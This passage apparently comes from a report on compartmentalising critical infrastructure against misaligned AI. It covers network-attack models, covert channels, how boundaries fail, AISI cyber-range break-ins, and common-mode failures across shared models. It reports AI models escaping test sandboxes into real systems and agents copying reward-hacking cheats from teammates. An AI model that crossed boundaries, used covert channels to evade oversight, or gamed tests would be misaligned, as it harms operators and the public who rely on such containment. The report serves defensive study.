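If value is proportional to the number of working sites, the last two columns apply. Separating the sites then loses nothing, so more compartments are always better and the designer should isolate every site. If value is the square of size, division greatly reduces value even without an attack, as the earlier count of pairs showed.

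Between these cases, suppose a compartment's value is its size raised to a power α greater than 1. The best number of compartments for k attacks is then αk/(α − 1), which gives three compartments per attack when α = 1.5 and eleven when α = 1.1. Goyal and Vigier's example with α = 3 and two attacks has three components, which matches the formula. Modest disagreements about the value of connection can therefore greatly change the best design.

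All of this assumes that an attack is certain. If a single attack instead comes with probability θ, the undivided network is worth 1 − θ of its full value on average. Splitting it in two gives (1 − θ)/2 + θ/4, or 1/2 − θ/4, which is larger only if θ exceeds 2/3. With m compartments the threshold is m/(m + 1), so for 20 it is over 95%. A designer who cares about the average would therefore rarely divide such a network, but one who cares only about the worst case would divide it however small θ was, because two compartments guarantee 25% of the value and an attack on the undivided network could destroy all of it.

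Squared value probably overstates the loss from dividing most infrastructure. A hospital with electricity is useful even if the power lines to the next region are disconnected. Suppose 90% of an infrastructure's value comes from sites that work alone and 10% from pairs that can reach each other. Twenty compartments would keep 90.5% of the total value with no attack and 86% after one attack. They would keep more value on average than the undivided design if θ exceeded about 10%. If only 1% of the value came from connection, the threshold would be about 1%. In this model, dividing a network into many compartments is worthwhile on average when the chance of an attack that would destroy everything exceeds the share of value that comes from connection.

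### When each owner buys its own protection

In the games so far, one designer controls everything. Real infrastructure has many owners, and each decides how much to spend on security. In *Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015), a designer chooses the links, but each node's owner decides whether to protect it. An adversary then strikes one node. If that node is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise the attack spreads to every node it can reach without passing through a protected one.

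Each owner's benefit is the number of surviving nodes it can reach, including its own, minus what it spends on protection. With 30 nodes and an intelligent adversary, the best designs are as follows:

| Cost of protecting one node | If the designer also buys the protection | If each owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | All connected and protected | All connected and protected |
| 2 to 13 | A star with only its centre protected | All connected and protected |
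| 13 to 23 | A star with only its centre protected | A star of 23 with its centre protected, and a separate group of 7 |
| 23 to 616 | A star with only its centre protected | Two unprotected groups of 15 |
| Over 616 | Two unprotected groups of 15 | Two unprotected groups of 15 |

The group of seven is a decoy. Destroying it removes 7² = 49 units of value, while destroying an outer node of the star removes 23² − 22² = 45, so the adversary attacks the group. Without it, the owners of the star's outer nodes would all pay for protection to divert the attack to someone else. When protection costs more than 23, even the centre's owner would refuse to pay, so the designer uses two equal compartments instead. In this model, the designer divides the network partly to deal with owners who spend too much or too little on protection.

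Some owners do spend too little on security. A later version of Cerdeiro and colleagues' paper, *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, cites a BBC report about the bank through which attackers infiltrated the payment-messaging network SWIFT in 2016. The bank had no firewall and used second-hand routers that cost $10.

The best design against random attacks can instead be a dense network. An owner who faces little risk of contagion has little reason to buy protection, so the designer may connect every node to every other to make the danger obvious. The extra links are there to get owners to buy protection, not because dense networks resist random attacks better. With 30 nodes, this design is best only if protection costs between 1 and about 2. As the cost rises further, the best design is again a star with a protected centre, and then two groups of 15.

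*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) gives a more optimistic answer. Its model has no designer. Each party buys its own links and may buy immunity, and an attacker then infects one node. The infection spreads through every vulnerable node it can reach.

Doubez and colleagues studied equilibria, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choices. Except in trivial equilibria, where nobody has links or nobody is immune, the total value after an attack is n² minus an amount that grows only in proportion to n. For large networks, this is about as good as having no attacker. The result holds for attackers who strike at random, those who infect as many nodes as possible and those who try to minimize the value that remains. Against the last kind, large equilibrium networks are connected, and the attack destroys at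 most one node and leaves the rest connected. Self-interested parties can thus build a robust network without dividing it.

The good result depends on immunity that never fails and an attacker who strikes only once. Even then, it fails for some attackers. Doubez and colleagues constructed an attacker whose preferences about targets support a bad equilibrium, in which nine nodes are connected and the rest are isolated. If links and immunity each cost 6, the total value for 1,000 nodes is 1,017, compared with nearly a million in a good equilibrium. Most of that loss comes from links the parties never build, and very little comes from the attack itself. An adversary could therefore do great harm just by making the parties afraid to connect.

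### The difficulty of finding the best attack

In large networks, the most damaging attack is often too hard to find. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018), in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, studied an attacker who captures nodes one at a time before a deadline. The time needed to capture each node after the first is the sum of its links and units of defence, divided by the number of its neighbours that the attacker already holds. A node with five links and three units of defence takes eight units of time to capture if the attacker holds one neighbour, and four if the attacker holds two. The attacker has to find the order that captures the most nodes before the deadline.

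Waniek and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They showed that anyone who could solve it quickly could also quickly solve a covering problem known to be hard. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into pieces of a given size is similarly hard.

But an attacker doesn't need the best attack. In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) compared 30 methods for breaking up networks on 185 real networks with up to 1.69 million nodes. The newer methods based on machine learning did not consistently beat strong older ones. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) reports that leading methods usually differ by a percentage point or two. Such similar results don't prove that the methods are close to the best possible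 attack, since all of them could fall short in the same way. However, simple methods came very close to it in the small, highly modular networks where De Abreu and colleagues could check.

An effective attack may also give little warning. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) reports that the large connected core disappears abruptly under a method designed to break networks up optimally, even in networks with very different distributions of links. An operator who saw only slight damage after the first few losses could easily conclude that the network was withstanding them.

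The best sequence is also easy to find in some simple networks. Waniek and colleagues give efficient methods for stars (including the defended star that the economists recommend), for trees and for groups in which every node links to every other. They also give an exact method for small networks of any shape, which takes about 2ⁿn² steps for n nodes. This is infeasible for 1,000 sites, but dividing them into 20 compartments can make an attack easier to plan. An attacker who treats each compartment as a single node needs only about 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

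The hardness of the problem also makes defence harder, because defenders have to predict the best attack to choose the best defence. In a large, irregular network, they may never know whether they have found that attack. Compartments with perfect boundaries avoid this difficulty for harm that spreads. If an adversary can attack at most k compartments, the most it can destroy is the combined size of the k largest.

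## Whether boundaries hold against a capable AI system

That limit depends on the fifth premise, that nothing crosses a boundary. Real boundaries nearly always let something through. A power station that exchanged nothing with the outside world could not report its output or take instructions, so its owner would soon connect it. Designers have to let useful traffic through while keeping harm out, and a capable AI system may find ways to do harm with the traffic they allow.

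### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Computers could already stop a program from reading or changing files without permission. Lampson asked how to stop a program that has permission to read the data from passing it to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem.

Some leaks use storage. For example, the program may write to a file that its owner can read later. Others use a legitimate channel, meant to carry information out. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program, which the owner has to see. If the program can choose among 1,000 different amounts, each bill can carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). With one bill a month, a 128-bit encryption key would take 13 months to leak. If only two amounts were possible, it would take more than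 ten years.

The hardest leaks to stop use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For instance, a busy program slows down the computer it runs on, and another program on that computer can detect the slowdown. Such a channel may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that it can carry a message reliably as long as the first program has any effect on the computer's performance.

Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it, but Lampson considered this total isolation quite impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. A weaker rule lets the program call others if each is also confined or is trusted not to leak information. The operating system has to be trusted, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel through which information could leak in a system of even moderate complexity. Known channels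 can be blocked by fixing in advance what the program may put into them, for example by making it run at a set pace. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

Limiting a channel's data rate protects secrets better than machinery, because an instruction to open a breaker can be a single bit. However, a covert channel needs a receiver that is looking for the message, so it could help two copies of a misaligned AI system coordinate, but it can't take over a healthy machine that isn't listening. For infrastructure, the greater danger is probably ordinary traffic that the receiving machine acts on, such as commands and software updates.

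### What each kind of boundary assumes

Four common kinds of boundary fail in different ways:

| Boundary | What it lets through | What has to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Physical gap | Nothing by wire or radio | The gap really exists, and nobody carries harm across by hand |
| One-way link, whose hardware can send data in only one direction | Data in that direction | Data going that way can do no harm, and no other route leads back |
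| Filtered link, such as a firewall | Traffic that meets a set of rules | The rules can tell harmful traffic from harmless, and the attacker can't take over the filter |
| Software isolation, such as a sandbox | Requests to an operating system or another shared layer | The shared layer and the processor have no flaw that the program can exploit |

A physical gap requires the fewest assumptions about software, but its owner can easily be wrong about whether it exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were taking security tests in what everyone believed were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one case because it left out a set of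 tests that nobody knew had internet access.

The protection a one-way link gives depends on its direction. If a link can only send readings out of a power station, an AI system that had taken over the head office's computers could not use it to send commands to the station. But an AI system inside the station could still send false readings and mislead the people who rely on them. The link also rules out remote control, so it is useful for little besides monitoring.

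Filters are more flexible but easier to defeat. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers controlled the device that enforced the division, so its rules no longer restricted them.

Software isolation is the usual boundary around AI agents because it is cheap and lets them do useful work. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left isolated test environments through a shared internal service and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI detected them only eleven days after they gained internet access. The incident shows the general weakness that Lampson's second rule addresses, because the models could call a service that was neither confined with them nor secure enough to trust.

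Running a grid requires two-way communication, so operators can't use air gaps or one-way links everywhere. They can use them where only monitoring is necessary, which leaves fewer places where containment depends entirely on a filter or a sandbox.

### What persistence does to a small chance

The earlier contagion example had a threshold at a leak probability of about 5.3%, above which harm can spread through most of the 20 compartments. A boundary that stops 999 attempts out of 1,000 seems comfortably below it. But if each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

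1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the 55th attempt takes this chance past the threshold, and 1,000 attempts raise it to 63%. Making the boundary ten times stronger only makes the attacker try ten times as often:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts to pass the 5.3% threshold | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55 | 693 | 4,603 |
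| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 54,000 | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

Human attackers get tired and have to be paid, whereas software can keep trying at little cost. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models in the July incident took about 17,600 actions over a few days. Most of the actions failed, but together they allowed the models to advance. If all 17,600 had been independent attempts on one boundary, each would have needed a chance of success below about one in 325,000 to stay under the threshold. Many were probably exploration or preparation instead, but the figure gives a sense of how many attempts a boundary may have to withstand.

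Attempts to breach software are often far from independent. A program usually responds to the same input in the same way, so an attack that fails once will keep failing until something changes. Suppose one boundary in 1,000 is open to a particular attack and the rest are immune. An attacker who repeats that attack 1,000 times on a randomly chosen boundary still has only a 0.1% chance of getting through. Suppose instead that one boundary in ten falls to 1% of attempts and the others never fail. The average chance per attempt is again 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen boundary have about a 10% chance of success, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent.

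Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. If exactly one of 1,000 possible weaknesses is real and the attacker tries each of them once, the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but the full search is certain to succeed. An AI system that records its failures and tries something different each time is closer to this case than to blind repetition. The independent formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success, and an operator who knows only how often single attempts fail can't tell which.

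Limiting the number of attempts works whatever the pattern. If the boundary closes after ten failures and stays closed until someone has investigated, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per independent attempt gets through only about 1% of the time, well below the threshold. This requires defenders to recognize the failures as attempts to cross the boundary, and to respond before the attacker has made many more.

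### Layers

Security engineers rarely rely on a single barrier. NCSC New Zealand, the government's cyber security centre, tells organizations to assume that attackers will get in. It recommends using several layers of defence, monitoring for suspicious behaviour inside the network, and exposing fewer systems, especially industrial controls, to the internet.

In the best case, layers of protection fail independently. If three such layers each stop 90% of attempts, an attacker with one try has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of getting through. If there is also a 2% chance that all three share a weakness that opens every one of them, such as a flaw in the same operating system, the attacker's chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. A fourth layer with the same weakness lowers this only to 2.01%. Three different layers therefore let far fewer attacks through than four similar ones,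 although they are harder to maintain.

Layers also lose much of their value if attackers can keep the access they have gained. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three layers and must start again from outside after every failure, passing all three takes 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can stay behind each layer after passing it needs only about 30, or ten per layer. Simon's second watchmaker benefited from stable subassemblies in the same way, because an interruption did not undo the ones he had finished. Defenders can force attackers to start again by finding intruders between layers and removing them, for instance by replacing passwords and wiping machines.

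### What formal proof can add

Testing can't establish that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, because nobody can try every input. A formal proof sometimes can, by deriving a property of the program from its code in steps that a computer checks. If that property rules out an attack, the attack has zero chance of succeeding, however many times it is tried. Formal proof is the only method considered here that offers a bound on what software will do rather than just a low failure rate.

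The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system, which keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a precise specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission.

Such effort was impractical for most software, but AI systems are changing that. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. A separate program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, but people still have to check that each theorem states the property they need.

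The new theorems are often narrower than those for seL4, so the two projects' costs aren't directly comparable. For example, the proof for one RISC-V library covers only crashes caused by memory errors, in test programs that do one thing at a time and with inputs up to a set size. The guarantee wouldn't apply if an operator used the library with larger inputs or in a program that did several things at once.

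Even a broad proof relies on assumptions about the world outside the code. The proofs for seL4 assume that the processor works as described and that certain low-level code is correct. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could expose protected data even when the software had no bug. The kernel's confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, including the one in Lampson's example of a program that slows down its computer.

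Verification doesn't prevent damage that the specification allows. If the specification lets a control room open every breaker in a region, verified software will open them all for a misaligned AI system that has gained control of the room. Proof is therefore most useful for small components with a simple job, such as a filter that passes only readings. Most infrastructure also contains older equipment whose code its owners can't inspect, and a proof about a new component doesn't cover the old device beside it.

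### Tests on simulated networks

The most direct evidence on whether current boundaries hold comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that they can attack safely. AISI explains that real attacks involve dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, so success on isolated hacking puzzles is weak evidence that a model could carry one out.

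Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports results for two earlier ranges, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest range so far. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
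| The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a company network with stronger defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 60% success rate over 32 steps would require 98.4% reliability at each one, while 30% over seven steps would require only 84%. The industrial steps therefore seem to have been considerably harder for the model. But three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and newer models would probably do better. Even at 30%, an attacker with ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

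Of these tests, Zero Energy bears most directly on compartments, because its designers divided the network into corporate, management and research parts. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research part. The designers had not planted any route to it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the network's security architecture. Two models still succeeded without human help in every run they completed.

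Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for caution. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services and old equipment that most organizations have. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first getting past the outer machines, so the result is weaker evidence about the outer boundary than about the inner ones.

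Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts, so the test is not a realistic forecast of attacks on a well-staffed company. But it does isolate the fifth premise, which concerns what boundaries do by themselves, and the result is discouraging.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. This limitation matters less for a misaligned AI system, which might ignore its training to refuse harmful work, although separate filters might still stop it.

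### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks have so far been less impressive. In November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's judgment that established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attackers used well-known weaknesses. Their tools were fast, cheap and thorough, but also noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

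The November judgement is good evidence that ordinary boundaries still have value, since an operator who closes known weaknesses defeats most current attackers. It is weaker evidence about a capable misaligned AI system, because the attackers often relied on cheap open models rather than the strongest ones, and the agency could only judge attacks that somebody had noticed. A week later, AISI announced that two models had broken into a network built with many of the recommended protections. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published in December, warned in its summary that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November judgement still describes the attacks that organizations are facing, but it should not reassure anyone about the attacks that the best models could carry out.

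Other tests suggest that strong defences still stop some models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It succeeded on 52% of tasks that required evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, even though it scored 100% in two other areas.

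A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened". An operator therefore can't assume that a system is safe because someone has called it hardened.

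### How close today's systems are to the adversary of theory

The adversary in the economists' games sees the whole network, finds the most damaging attack and carries it out without mistakes. Today's AI systems are much weaker in these respects. They usually have to discover a network's layout as they go, fail at most of what they try and often attract attention. But they are stronger in another respect, because real AI systems have crossed boundaries that their operators trusted, while even a perfect adversary in Goyal and Vigier's model can't cross from one component to another.

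Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

In October, the evaluation group METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal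 a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

If the reviewers are right, the leak probability is low at present mainly because the attackers are weak, and it could rise without any change to the boundaries. METR's later work suggests that attackers may not stay weak. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Both papers concern AI research rather than break-ins,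 but a model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time before more capable attackers arrive.

The Zero Energy results show how quickly an estimate of a boundary's strength can go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every run. By December, two of its successors had succeeded in every run they completed on the same range. An operator testing those boundaries would have estimated a leak probability near zero with the July model and near one with the later models. Grid equipment often stays in service for decades, so its owners have good reason to prefer boundaries that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as one-way links, which don't carry commands backwards however capable the model is.

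## Shared models, shared suppliers and people as routes between compartments

The sixth premise is that the AI system and its effects stay within one compartment. This premise can fail even if nothing crosses a boundary, because operators who have never communicated may have installed the same model or bought from the same supplier. For example, a one-way link between two power stations gives no protection against an AI model that already runs in both. People can also carry an AI system's influence across a boundary, and some harms spread outside the infrastructure.

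### What counts as one AI system

A bank, a water company and a ministry may all use the same AI model. "One AI system" could mean a single running copy, every copy of the model, or a group of models with a common origin. A model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it, and every copy has the same weights. Developers also adapt old models into new ones and train different models on overlapping data, so models with different names can have the same flaw.

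In the running example of 20 equal compartments, suppose ten use model A, six use model B and four use model C, and that B and C are adapted from the same older model. Even with perfect boundaries, the largest loss depends on what the AI system includes:

| What acts against its operators | Compartments where it starts | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy of any model | 1 | 5% |
| Every copy of model A | 10 | 50% |
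| Models B and C, through a flaw in the model they came from | 10 | 50% |
| All three models, through a flaw in training data they have in common | 20 | 100% |

The boundaries confine each copy to its own 50 sites, but they don't limit how many copies misbehave. If a model behaves badly after a certain date or in response to some public event, every copy can do so at the same moment without communicating or planning together.

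Compartments can also depend on the same servers, since many organizations use a model hosted by its developer or a cloud company. An outage there cuts off every compartment from the model at once, and an intruder there may be able to reach them all. Running the model on local computers removes this shared dependency, but the copies still have the same weights.

*Load-Bearing*, a study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can manage the risks. They describe AI as increasingly essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, with investment concentrated in a handful of companies. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so failures could pass back and forth between AI and these services, as they do in the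 model of two mutually dependent networks. They also expect AI to gradually replace human labour and leave people fewer chances to intervene. If a compartment's staff can no longer work without the model, the compartment can't really run on its own.

The study describes dependence on AI in general, whereas the losses in the table depend on how many operators use the same model or supplier. Concentration makes such overlap likely. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes an argument from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that a single attack on the AI sector could cascade across several industries. *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) describes how Iranian drones struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle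 East region. Customers with no links to each other faced the same problem on the same day, although those able to move to another region could get around it.

### The beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-mode failures, which have a shared cause, matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spares. The nuclear industry led the study of these failures, beginning with a reactor safety report in 1975. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components likely to fail together because they have similar jobs, manufacturers, maintenance or surroundings. Copies of an AI model have the same manufacturer, usually get the same updates and often do similar jobs.

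The simplest way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model. Let each of n systems fail with probability p in a given year, and let β be the share of failures that come from a cause common to all of them. The probability that all n fail together is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The second term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it soon becomes negligible as n grows. The first term doesn't depend on n at all. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it is one in a thousand:

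| Number of systems | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

After the third system, adding more does almost nothing to prevent total failure. Only a smaller β or a smaller p would help.

The common cause is also hard to notice beforehand. An operator with 20 systems should expect 0.2 failures a year in both columns. The chance of at least one failure in a year is slightly lower with the common cause, at 16.6% instead of 18.2%, because some of the failures happen together in one rare disaster. An operator exposed to the common cause could have a better record than its neighbours for decades and still face a far greater risk of losing all its systems at once.

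The software company PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the method's main simplification, which is that a common cause always disables every system in the group. Real causes often disable only some of them, so the method can overstate the danger. It may understate the danger from a misaligned AI model, because engineers estimate β from past accidents. If every copy of the AI model has the same hidden tendency to misbehave in some situation, nearly all such failures have a common cause, so β is close to 1 and twenty copies are little safer than one.

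### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March and withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had reached enough machines to crash millions. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

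Each computer received the update directly from CrowdStrike, a supplier its owner trusted, and not from another victim, so a firewall between a hospital and an airline made no difference. Similarly, identical equipment exposed 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the same attackers in 2025. Those attackers still had to break into each farm, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had already agreed to accept its updates.

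CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* states that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were not affected. This is good evidence that diversity can limit a common-mode failure, since the supplier and the day were the same and only the operating system differed. Diversity helped only organizations that could do the same work on the unaffected computers.

Recovery took much longer than the mistake itself because many computers kept crashing and restarting, which made it hard to send them a correction. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

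### Programs that fail together

Using different software in each compartment should lower β, but different software can still contain the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

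Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests, so joint failures were ten times as common. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

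The experiment used only one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson warn that its result may not hold for other programs. They argue only that engineers can't assume diversity will deliver its full theoretical benefit. For software as reliable as life-critical systems need, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

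AI models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so an operator who buys the best model from each of several developers may get less diversity than expected.

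A buyer may also be unable to tell that two models have a common origin. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The study also included a simulation of 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected by every employer (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% were. Some of that agreement was surely correct, since a weak applicant should do badly with every employer. But the result shows that separate decisions can be far from independent.

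The study is weak evidence about how often different models would turn against their operators together, because it examined wrong exam answers rather than misaligned goals, and its models are now old. It is stronger evidence against assuming that they would do so independently.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another's ordinary work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to cheat, for instance by writing code that returns the answer the test expects. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

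Catching the cheat helped only partly. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Vaid chose at random which agents were next to the planted cheater, but not which agents had other cheating neighbours, so this gap may overstate the effect of exposure. But the experiments with the shared record, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw, also suggest that exposure increases cheating.

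Network shape seemed to matter somewhat. Cheating reached 26% of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and 34% in networks with random links. The premise about division would predict a difference in this direction, but the experiment had little power to detect one, and the clusters overlapped, so they were not compartments.

Other results are more encouraging for separation. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. On a second problem, all the agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. Starting each task with a fresh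 agent may therefore be a useful boundary.

Infrastructure compartments could spread a bad practice in the same way, through the code, reports or maintenance logs they exchange, even if a filter removed all malicious software. However, the experiments involved cheating on a programming test, which is very different from sabotaging a power grid, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### What diversity can and can't do

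If every compartment used a truly independent model, the failure of any one model could destroy only 5% of the sites. Writing several independent versions used to be too expensive for most software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, but that AI models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if the same AI model writes all the versions, they may contain the same mistakes.

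Diversity also makes small incidents more common. If one model runs every compartment and has a 1% chance of turning against its operators in a given year, there is a 1% chance of losing everything. If 20 compartments each run an independent model with the same 1% chance, there is an 18% chance of losing at least one compartment, but almost no chance of losing them all. The expected loss is 1% of the compartments in both cases. Diversity is still the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to avoid the worst case, provided that the boundaries between compartments hold.

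The trade-off is harder to judge if some models are safer than others. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view, while several other models usually copied it. Vaid notes that another research team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Suppose the best model has a 0.5% chance of failure and 19 alternatives each have a 2% chance. Using all 20 would nearly quadruple the expected loss, from 0.5% to about 1.9%, but would remove a 1-in-200 chance of total loss. Operators could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

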